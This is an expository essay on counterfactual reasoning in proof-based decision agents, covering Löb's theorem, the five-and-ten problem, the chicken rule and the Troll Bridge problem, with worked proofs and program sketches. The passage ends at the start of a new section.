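# Counterfactual reasoning and spurious proofs of bad outcomes in decision-making agents

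## What does it mean for an agent to reason about its own actions?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. The standard advice is to work out what each action would lead to and take the one with the best result. This requires the agent to assess every option, including the ones it will reject. Rejected options cause trouble for an agent that can study its own workings, because it may be able to prove from a description of itself that it will not take a certain action. In standard logic, "if I take this action, disaster follows" is true whenever the agent does not take the action. So an agent can refuse an action because of a spurious proof that the action ends badly, meaning a proof that exists only because the agent refuses. The central example is the Troll Bridge problem, which Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski wrote up. In this problem, an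 agent becomes certain that crossing a bridge would be disastrous, whatever the probability or size of the danger.

Most models of rational choice avoid the difficulty by placing the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game, where the game is a function from the player's button presses to pictures on the screen. An agent inside its world has no such function available. Its choice is part of the world it is trying to understand, and since it takes only one of its possible actions, it is unclear what "the result" of any other action refers to.

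Two short programs make the situation exact. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses a world about as simple as a world can be, shown here with "left" and "right" as the two actions:

```
def U():                    # the world
    if A() == left:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5
```

The agent is a program, A(). The world is another program that runs A() and uses the resulting action to compute the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. A() has access to the source code of both programs, including its own (quining is a standard technique for writing a program that contains its own text). "What will I do?" and "How does my utility depend on what I do?" are therefore mathematical questions about what these programs output.

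Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem to show that nobody has a settled account of what an untaken action would have led to, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger number. They are not raising it because they expect real machines to be misled by deductions about themselves.

### Peano arithmetic and provability

An agent that studies programs mathematically needs a theory to prove things in, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out PA's axioms. They specify how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave, and they include the principle of induction. By this principle, a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and passes from each number to the next.

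A theory of numbers can also deal with proofs and programs, because both are finite strings of symbols and a number can encode any such string. Checking whether one string is a correct proof of another is a mechanical task, and PA can express it as a relation between numbers. "Some number encodes a proof of X from the axioms of PA" is therefore itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it □X and read it "X is provable". Three rules govern the box:

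- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y): a proof of "if X then Y" and a proof of X combine into a proof of Y.
- PA proves □X → □□X, which is the first rule stated inside PA.

None of them licenses the step from □X back to X. That gap matters a great deal below.

The arrow stands for material implication. "A → B" means "not A, or B", so it is false only when A is true and B is false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true because 7 is not even. This convention is standard in mathematics, but it gives odd results when A describes a choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a world that pays 3 for the action High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "A() = Med → U() = 3", and the same statement with any other number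 in place of 3, although the world pays 2 for Med. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action, whether or not it does. The forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls statements like these "silly" counterfactuals, and objects that no one can say exactly what separates them from serious ones.

We also need Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The theorem states that PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. More generally, no consistent theory that contains PA and has mechanically checkable axioms can prove its own consistency.

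The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a compact argument that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, meaning that G is true exactly if PA does not prove it. Suppose PA proved G. Then it would prove □G by the first rule and ¬□G by the equivalence, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The three rules allow this argument to be carried out within PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

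People who accept the axioms of PA as true of the numbers will take □⊥ to be false. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this, and adding □⊥ to it as an axiom produces no contradiction. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, even though its designers do. The troll in the Troll Bridge problem exploits this.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a mirror image of Gödel's sentence: a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H, so that H is true exactly if it is provable. Nothing obvious settles whether H is provable. If it is, it is true; if it is not, it is false; both seem to hang together. Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 with a theorem that reaches well beyond it. For any sentence X:

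**If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.**

PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves Henkin's sentence H. PA can prove a formalized version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□X → X) → □X.

The result is surprising because □X → X seems like a weak claim. It means only that if PA proves X, then X is true. Every sentence of this form is true, because everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. Yet PA proves □X → X only when it already proves X, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains.

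The post *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* uses Gödel's second theorem to give a short proof, which appears below with one step filled in.

1. Suppose PA proves □X → X. Then PA also proves the contrapositive, ¬X → ¬□X.
2. Let PA + ¬X be the theory that adds ¬X to the axioms of PA. It proves ¬□X, that is, "PA does not prove X".
3. "PA does not prove X" amounts to "PA + ¬X is consistent". If PA proves X, then PA + ¬X proves both X and ¬X. In the other direction, if PA + ¬X yields a contradiction, then PA has refuted ¬X and so proves X. The reasoning is elementary, and PA can carry it out.
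4. So PA + ¬X proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬X is inconsistent.
5. An inconsistent PA + ¬X means that PA refutes ¬X. So PA proves X.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Substituting ⊥ for X turns □X → X into □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥.

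In ordinary mathematics, Löb's theorem mostly limits what can be proved, because one rarely has a proof of □X → X (if X is provable, then X is true) without already having a proof of X. But if an agent is a program that searches for a proof of X and acts to make X true when it finds one, then □X → X follows from the program's code, and Löb's theorem implies X.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies this result to a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though mutual defection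 looks just as coherent when each program's action depends on a proof about the other's. To see why, let X be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The code guarantees □X → X, so PA proves X by Löb's theorem. Both proof searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

This proof makes its own conclusion true, and in FairBot's case the result is welcome. But the theorem doesn't restrict the content of X, so it also applies when X is a sentence about how badly some action turns out, if finding a proof of X would lead the agent to act in a way that makes X true.

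### An agent that acts on proofs

Proof-based decision theory turns the search for proofs into a general rule of choice: take the action for which the highest utility is provable. Its other names are modal UDT and MUDT, after updateless decision theory, the family of theories it belongs to. Soares and Fallenstein give it as a search from the best outcome downwards. Simplified to single actions, it is this:

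```
def A():
    for u in utilities, from highest to lowest:
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return the default action
```

Both lists are finite. No real computer could carry out the test in the middle, since no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, so the definition assumes an oracle that can. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not software. Versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length behave nearly the same way, with some extra bookkeeping.

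In the world with payoffs 10 and 5, the agent first considers utility 10. If it tries "left" before "right", it checks whether PA proves "A() = left → U() = 10". PA proves this from the world's code alone, so the agent goes left.

Suppose instead that "right" comes first in its list. The agent then checks whether PA proves "A() = right → U() = 10". Since going right yields 5, this implication can hold only if the agent does not go right, so proving it would amount to proving that the agent does not go right. But if the agent found such a proof, it would go right, making the proved statement false. As long as PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the search moves on to "left". The order of the search matters because the agent would act on a spurious proof of the best outcome and thereby make its conclusion false.

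More generally, whenever the agent takes action a because it found a proof of "A() = a → U() = u", the first half of the implication is true, so the agent does receive u. But it may miss a better action if PA cannot prove that action's good result. The search then moves down to lower utilities, and the agent settles for one of those. An agent that organises its search differently has even less protection. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent takes a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten.

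Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* models the idea with two sentences of PA. Someone offers the agent chocolate. A is true if the agent answers "yes", and U is true if it gets chocolate. The agent answers "yes" exactly if PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate, so A ↔ □(A → U). In an ordinary offer, the agent gets chocolate exactly if it answers "yes", so U ↔ A. PA then trivially proves A → U, so the agent answers "yes" and gets the chocolate.

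If the offer is reversed, so that "no" earns the chocolate, then U ↔ ¬A. The implication A → U becomes A → ¬A, which is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent answers "yes" if and only if PA proves that it does not: A ↔ □¬A. Slepnev observes that as long as PA is consistent, A is false and the agent correctly answers "no". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows more generally that PA proves any such sentence is equivalent to □⊥. If A were true, PA would prove ¬A. PA would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore prove A, so PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬A, so A is true.

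So PA proves that this agent answers "yes" only if PA is inconsistent, and by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove that the agent won't answer "yes". This doesn't harm the agent, since nothing in the chocolate problem depends on whether PA is consistent, but it could in a world whose payoffs depend on □⊥.

### Expected utility, EDT and CDT

Proofs deal in certainties. Most decision theory deals in probabilities, and ranks actions by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is:

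EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) · u(o)

Here o ranges over the outcomes, u(o) is the utility of o, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent takes action a. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cross an ordinary rickety bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing if crossed. Crossing safely has utility 10, a collapse has utility −100, and staying put has utility 0. The expected utility of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the agent should cross. If a collapse has utility −1,000 instead, the expected utility of crossing drops to −0.1 and the agent should stay. The decision depends on both the probability and the size of the harm, as it should. The probabilities themselves depend on how we interpret the supposition in Pₐ(o), and the main theories disagree about that.

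Evidential decision theory (EDT) interprets Pₐ(o) as the conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of o given that the agent takes a. An action counts as good if learning that one had taken it would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a consequence of this with a blackmail case. An honest researcher can predict an agent perfectly from its source code, and knows whether a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million. The researcher sends a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is therefore correlated with a loss of $100 million and refusing with a loss of $150 million. An EDT agent pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

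Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what it would cause. In one common formalisation, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between its action and the action's usual causes, sets the action to *a*, and traces the effects forward. Paying the researcher has no effect on the scandal, so CDT refuses to pay. CDT also has awkward cases, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so CDT defects for every p. But identical programs given identical inputs must give the same output, so both defect and earn 1 each, when both cooperating would have earned them 2 each. Some authors also use the name CDT more loosely, for any theory that evaluates actions with some kind of counterfactual instead of conditional probability.

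For an agent that knows its own code, EDT runs into a more basic obstacle. The definition of conditional probability is

P(o | a) = P(a and o) / P(a)

and standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If the agent is a deterministic program that returns "left", then "A() = left" follows from the code and has probability 1, and "A() = right" has probability 0. So does "A() = right, and the utility is 5", since it includes an impossible part. The probability of getting 5 given that the agent goes right is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Material implication assigns the untaken action every utility at once, and conditional probability assigns it none.

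CDT sets the action directly instead of conditioning on it, so it does not divide by P(a). This requires a graph in which the action is a single node that the agent can detach from its causes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of the world contains no such node, only the transistors or neurons whose joint behaviour amounts to the action, and that no one has given a general method for deciding which of them make up the action.

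## How can an agent prove that the better option is worse?

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks sensible and takes the five. More thinking time does not help it, because its reasoning contains no logical mistake. The agent and its world are these two programs:

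```
def A():                    # the agent
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def U():                    # the world
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
```

The agent takes the 5 as soon as it finds a proof that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10. If the search ends without such a proof, the agent takes the 10. The agent receives exactly what it picks up, so one would expect the search to fail.

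### The proof

Let S be "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", or in symbols "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". S is one of the sentences the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. PA proves S as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of S. Since 5 > 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The world pays 5 to an agent that returns 5, so "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true.
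4. The agent returns only one action, so it does not return 10. The first half of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is therefore false, which makes the implication true.
5. Both parts of S hold, so S is true. The reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs, and PA can carry it out. So PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Step 2 assumes that the agent finds a proof if there is one. An agent with a provability oracle always does. For an agent with limited search time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the agent still takes the 5 if the limit is high enough.

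S is true because the agent gets 5 and doesn't take the 10, and every step above is sound. The agent's mistake is to treat "A() = 10 → U() = 0" as the answer to the counterfactual question "what would I get if I took the 10?" As a material implication, it is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, which makes the proof of S spurious. PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" directly from the world's code, but the agent ignores it because its program responds only to rankings that favour the 5.

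The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out that the agent's rule is equivalent to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, I take the 5". If PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then it proves S by steps 3 and 4. Conversely, if PA proves S, it proves that the 10 yields both 0 and 10, which is possible only if the agent does not take it. So the rule seemed to compare two amounts of money, but it never depended on them in the way its designer intended. Instead, it treats a proof that the agent will do something as a reason to do it, which it is not. The post compares the agent to someone choosing between drinking coffee, worth 1, and dying, worth −100, who resolves to die if they can prove that they will. Löb's theorem supplies that proof too.

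### Which proof comes first

The agent above treats its two options unequally, since it needs a proof to take the 5 but takes the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider a fairer agent, which acts on the first proof it finds that ranks one option above the other. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the world's code is so simple that the correct ranking has a very short proof.

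But a spurious proof can also be short, and it does not get much longer when the world gets more complicated. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, explains why in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. Any genuine proof that the 10 is worth 10 has to work through that computation, but a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches that part of the program. So an agent that checks shorter proofs first may well find the spurious one before a genuine one. If the long computation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the same agent might correctly take the 5, but for a spurious reason.

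The order of the search can also be random. Suppose a self-driving car has to choose between a fast route, which arrives at 1 pm, and a slow route, which arrives at 2 pm. Its software considers three arrival times, 1, 2 and 3 pm, and lists all nine sentences of the form "if I take the slow route I arrive at x, and if I take the fast route I arrive at y". It shuffles the list and goes through it in order, searching for a proof of each sentence that is at most a million characters long. When it proves one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

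Suppose the shuffle puts "slow route 2 pm, fast route 3 pm" at the top. If the car proves this sentence, it takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm. The part about the fast route is then also true, because the car does not take that route. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the proof fits in a million characters, the passenger arrives an hour late. Had "slow route 3 pm, fast route 1 pm" come up first, the car would have taken the fast route by the same argument, with an equally baseless belief about the slow one.

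cousin_it's own example removes the luck. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs endanger agents of this kind, and it answers a request for a precise version from two other forum members, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal. In it, a separate program Q supplies the agent with a proof. The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent checks whether Q's proof is valid and whether it shows that some action is best. If so, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it decides by its own methods.

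Q searches for a proof of one sentence, X: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent takes action 1 and settles for 5.

Every proof Q delivers is valid, so checking proofs does not protect the agent from whoever selects them. Nesov explains in a comment under the post that Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument and skips the natural ones, and the agent then acts on what Q delivers.

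A reader's comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, an earlier post on the same forum, makes a similar point about an agent that relies on estimated probabilities of logical sentences. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but an estimator gives 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2, so both sentences are true, the first vacuously. Someone who graded the estimator on how much probability it gave to false sentences would find no fault with it.

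### Can a program contain a model of itself?

A common objection is that this could never happen, because nothing can contain a complete model of itself and have room left for anything else. The objection holds for one kind of self-model. If a program tried to predict its output by running a full copy of itself, the copy would have to run another copy, and the process would never end.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons about its own source code rather than running it. The code is finite, and the agent can represent all of it by quining. The proof of S uses only two facts about the code: a proof that favours the 5 makes the program return 5, and the program returns only one action. Both a person and the agent can check this without simulating the agent's search.

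Cousin it gives an even smaller example in *AI cooperation in practice*. A program with access to its own source code searches for a proof, up to some length, that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if every search fails. The program returns 1, and it needs no more detailed model of itself than its source code.

A physical computer cannot record the state of every atom it consists of, so in that sense it has no perfect self-model. But engineers design digital hardware so that its behaviour is predictable without such a record. More detail would not have prevented the self-driving car's mistake, because the car's knowledge of itself was accurate and the mistake came from how it used that knowledge.

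A better objection is that the agent has no need to reason about itself in the first place. It could replace A() in the world's code by 5, run the result, do the same with 10, and compare. In the five-and-ten problem this works perfectly. The trouble is that a world may depend on the agent in more than one place. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone and leave another box with $1,000. As a program, it looks like this:

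```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0     # the prediction
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

Action 1 is to take only the closed box, and action 2 is to take both. If we substitute an action only in the last line, where the agent visibly chooses, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. If we treat "A() = 1" as a statement about what the program returns, it applies to both lines, and we can prove in PA that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and action 2 yields $1,000.

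Here the two calls are easy to spot. In a harder case, the predictor might use a differently written program that always gives the same answer as A(), and the agent would have to prove that the two agree. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains that the reason for studying implications about A(), even where substitution would be simpler, is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

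### Searching from the highest utility down

One repair is to have the agent choose the action with the highest provable utility, as proof-based decision theory does. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an early version, in which the agent collects every theorem of the form "A() = a → U() = u" that has a proof within some maximum length, then takes the action with the highest u. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the 10, provided that the proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" fits within the limit. A spurious "A() = 10 → U() = 0" would do no harm, since the agent uses the highest value it has found.

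The LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10* entry describes an obvious worry about this agent. The agent might reason: "I prefer $10 to $5, so I will never take the $5. 'I take the $5' is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything. So taking the $5 yields a million dollars, and I should take it." If this worked, the agent would overrate the worse option and choose it.

This argument fails because the agent cannot prove the opening claim, that it will never take the $5. It can prove that $5 and $10 are the natural values of the two bills, but to conclude that it takes the $10, it must also know that its search will not find a higher value for the $5. An inconsistent PA would prove every value for every action, so an agent with an unlimited search could rule out finding a higher value only by proving that PA is consistent.

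Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent's choice can depend heavily on which utility it tries to prove first. In this model, the agent has a provability oracle and tries the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order. It stores the first utility it can prove for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored utility. The utility the agent actually receives depends only on its action, and PA can prove what utility each action yields.

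Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the 10 and 5 first for the 5. The following argument then works in PA. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, then every implication that starts with "A() = 10" is provable, so the agent stores 0 for the 10. It stores 5 for the 5, so it takes the 5. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent doesn't take the 10. Since PA proves this conditional, Löb's theorem implies that PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent ends up with $5. If the agent instead tries 10 first for the 10, the argument fails, because the agent stores 10 for the 10 whatever else PA proves.

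This argument requires the agent to know the order of its own search. Besides proving that some spurious sentence has a proof, the agent must know that it would find that proof before a proof of a different utility for the same action. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this type are guaranteed the best available outcome in every such world only if they try the highest possible utility first for every action. Under any other strategy, let A be the action with the lowest first-tried utility, f, and suppose that another action, B, actually yields more than f. If PA proves that the agent rejects A, the agent stores f for A and, ties aside, a higher utility for B, so it does reject A. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent rejects A, and the agent does so however high A's actual utility is.

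### The chicken rule

The other repair stops the agent from proving what it will not do. Under the chicken rule, an agent that finds a proof that it will not take some action takes that action at once. Nesov, in the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, dates the rule to April 2011 and phrases it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The post appeared that December and gave the rule a precise setting, so the repair is older than cousin_it's published example of the fault. The rule is also called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

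For the five-and-ten problem, the agent becomes:

```
def A():
    for a in [10, 5]:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    for a in [10, 5]:
        find a u for which PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u found
```

We can now try the earlier proof of S on this agent.

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
2. From the world's code, PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10". The world cannot pay both amounts, so PA proves A() ≠ 10.
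3. The agent finds this proof at the start of its program and returns 10.
4. The world pays 10. So "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is false, and S is false with it.

The original agent made S true if it found a proof of S, but this one makes S false. PA therefore proves □S → ¬S instead of □S → S, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

PA might still be able to prove in some other way that the agent refuses the 10, which would bring back the spurious implications. The rule blocks this too, because it makes the agent take the 10, regardless of the money, if PA proves that it won't. To prove A() ≠ 10, PA would have to prove that it does not prove A() ≠ 10. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore cannot rule out that the agent takes the 10 because PA proved that it wouldn't.

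Reasoning from outside PA, we can see that this never happens. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then it never proves "A() ≠ a" for an action a that the agent would take because of that proof, so the opening loop finds nothing. PA also never proves two different utilities for the same action, since together they would imply that the agent does not take it. The agent therefore finds a utility of 10 for taking the 10 and 5 for taking the 5, and it takes the 10.

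The argument relies on PA being sound, not just consistent. A theory can prove a false statement without also proving its negation, so it can be consistent but unsound. The post originally said that a false prediction about the agent would make the theory inconsistent, but this was changed to "unsound" after a reader's correction.

The agent never learns in advance that it will take the 10. To prove this, it would have to prove that it will not take the 5, and then it would take the 5. Anyone who assumes that PA is sound can work out what the agent will do, but the agent, reasoning in PA, cannot.

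Starting with the highest utility has a similar effect without an explicit rule, because if the agent proved that it rejects some action, it would store the highest possible utility for that action.

### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one class of agents, only this rule or an equivalent is sure to win, but is still uneasy about it. An agent that follows the rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule or delete it as a pointless risk. And the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities. Benson-Tilsen treats the theorem as slight evidence that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge, and takes this as a reason to study agents that do not know every consequence.

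*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different problem, using an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it. A scan of the agent's brain might let one prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose the 5. If it chose the 10, it would also picture a 10, which contradicts the assumption that it pictures only the number it chooses. One can then prove any claim about the utility of choosing the 10. A perfect predictor could play the same role as the mental image. According to the post, the chicken rule does not help because the agent has proved something only about a correlate of its action, not about the action itself.

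This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that choosing the 10 leads to a contradiction, it has proved that the agent does not choose the 10, and the rule applies however PA reached that conclusion. The case does matter for an agent with a limited search, which might find a spurious utility for the 10 but miss the slightly different proof that it will not take the 10, unless its check for the rule extends at least as far as its search for utilities.

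The post's other objection is harder to answer. It calls the rule a hack that prevents one kind of contradiction without telling us how to construct a counterfactual. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives a partial answer. Its agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, if there is one, which gives "best" a definite meaning relative to PA even in a world where only one action is really possible. But this only prevents PA from proving the "silly" counterfactuals and does not define the serious ones.

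Slepnev introduced the oracle to remove the 2010 agent's length limit, an arbitrary number that the world's code doesn't determine. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* notes, however, that the algorithm has to compare utilities to find the highest, and that the oracle can settle every comparison between whole numbers or fractions but not between arbitrary real numbers.

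The order in which the agent checks its actions can matter too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, an agent that follows the chicken rule cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Now suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, are identical except that Ann's program first checks for a proof that it won't defect, and Bob's first checks for a proof that it won't cooperate.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so Ann's program would defect and Bob's would cooperate, giving them payoffs of 3 and 0 respectively. PA cannot rule out this case, so anything it proves must also hold there. The only payoff it could prove for defection by Ann's program is therefore 3, and the only one for cooperation by Bob's is 0. But Bob's program will not cooperate for a payoff of 0, so Ann's cannot get 3 by defecting, and a sound PA does not prove that it can. Ann's program therefore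 finds no provable payoff for defection, and the algorithm fails without choosing an action.

The trouble in this example comes from a situation that never arises, in which PA is inconsistent. Because of the chicken rule, PA cannot rule such situations out. In the five-and-ten problem, the only cases PA leaves open in which the agent takes the $5 are those in which PA has wrongly proved that it would not, so these cases determine what the agent can prove about taking the $5. This does no harm there, because a five-dollar bill is worth $5 whether or not PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen's theorem has a similar safeguard, since it covers only worlds where the payoff depends on the action and not on the reasoning behind it. The safeguard would be missing in a world where agents were penalized for acting on faulty logic.

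## How does the Troll Bridge problem make disaster look certain?

A traveller has to cross a river, either by wading or by using a bridge with a troll under it. The troll knows how the traveller reasons, and will blow up the bridge if and only if the traveller crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as relying on unsound logic. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

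Demski describes the problem in the post *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting all the results to Eisenstat and, with less confidence, the bridge and the troll to Benson-Tilsen. The problem grew out of an example without a bridge in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015). The traveller is an agent that follows proof-based decision theory, so it takes the ten-dollar bill in the five-and-ten problem. At the bridge, the same agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it wades across instead.

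The agent does all its reasoning in PA, so the troll tests for a dumb reason by checking whether PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including "crossing is worth 10", and an agent that crossed because of such a proof would have no real reason to cross.

### The two programs

The agent has two actions, "cross" and "stay", where "stay" means keeping off the bridge and wading. The world, including the troll, is this program:

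```
def U():                    # the world
    if A() == cross:
        if PA proves ⊥:
            return -10      # the troll blows up the bridge
        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return 0
```

The agent is the search from the highest utility down, with the loop written out:

```
def A():                    # the agent
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":  return cross
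    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":   return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":   return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":    return stay
    return stay             # default
```

As before, the agent has an oracle that answers each of these questions about provability. "A() = stay → U() = 0" follows directly from the world's code, so the search always ends by the fourth test and the program doesn't need to test for −10.

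Since PA is consistent, the troll will never blow up the bridge, and a program consisting of the single line "return cross" would collect 10. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski counts a problem as a genuine Troll Bridge only if the agent could, in some sense, just cross and be fine. If a troll punished everyone who crossed, refusing to cross would not be a sign of bad reasoning.

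### The proof

A commenter under *Troll Bridge* gives this argument. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Crossing is a good idea only if PA is consistent, so the agent has proved in PA that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up.

The full proof uses Löb's theorem. Let X be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10".

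1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Only two lines of the agent's program return "cross". So PA proves either "A() = cross → U() = 10" or "A() = cross → U() = 0".
4. PA also proves X, which assigns a different utility to crossing. The world pays only one amount, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. It follows that PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", because an implication with a false first half is true. The agent's first test looks for exactly this proof, and the agent crosses if there is one. PA can verify both facts, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
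6. PA now proves that the agent crosses and that it does not. So PA is inconsistent.
7. The agent is on the bridge and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.
8. Steps 3 to 7 show that, if PA proves X, then crossing implies a utility of −10. In other words, if PA proves X, then X is true. The argument uses only the two programs and the rules for the box, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □X → X.
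9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Step 5 is the least obvious. In symbols, it is a chain of three implications:

□(A() ≠ cross) → □(A() = cross → U() = 10) → □□(A() = cross → U() = 10) → □(A() = cross)

The middle arrow is the third rule for the box, and the last comes from the agent's first test.

Demski's original wording goes straight from step 3 to step 6, on the grounds that PA has proved that −10 equals 10 or 0. This skips necessary steps, because PA can prove both "crossing yields −10" and "crossing yields 10" without contradicting itself if the agent doesn't cross. A reader who got stuck here worked out the chain above and posted it. Demski explained it slightly differently, saying that the two conflicting implications would together prove that the agent stays, which a consistent PA cannot prove.

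The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or proves that it yields 0. Since X is a theorem, either proof would make PA inconsistent, by steps 4 to 6. So if PA is consistent, the agent stays and gets 0.

### Why only the explosion is left

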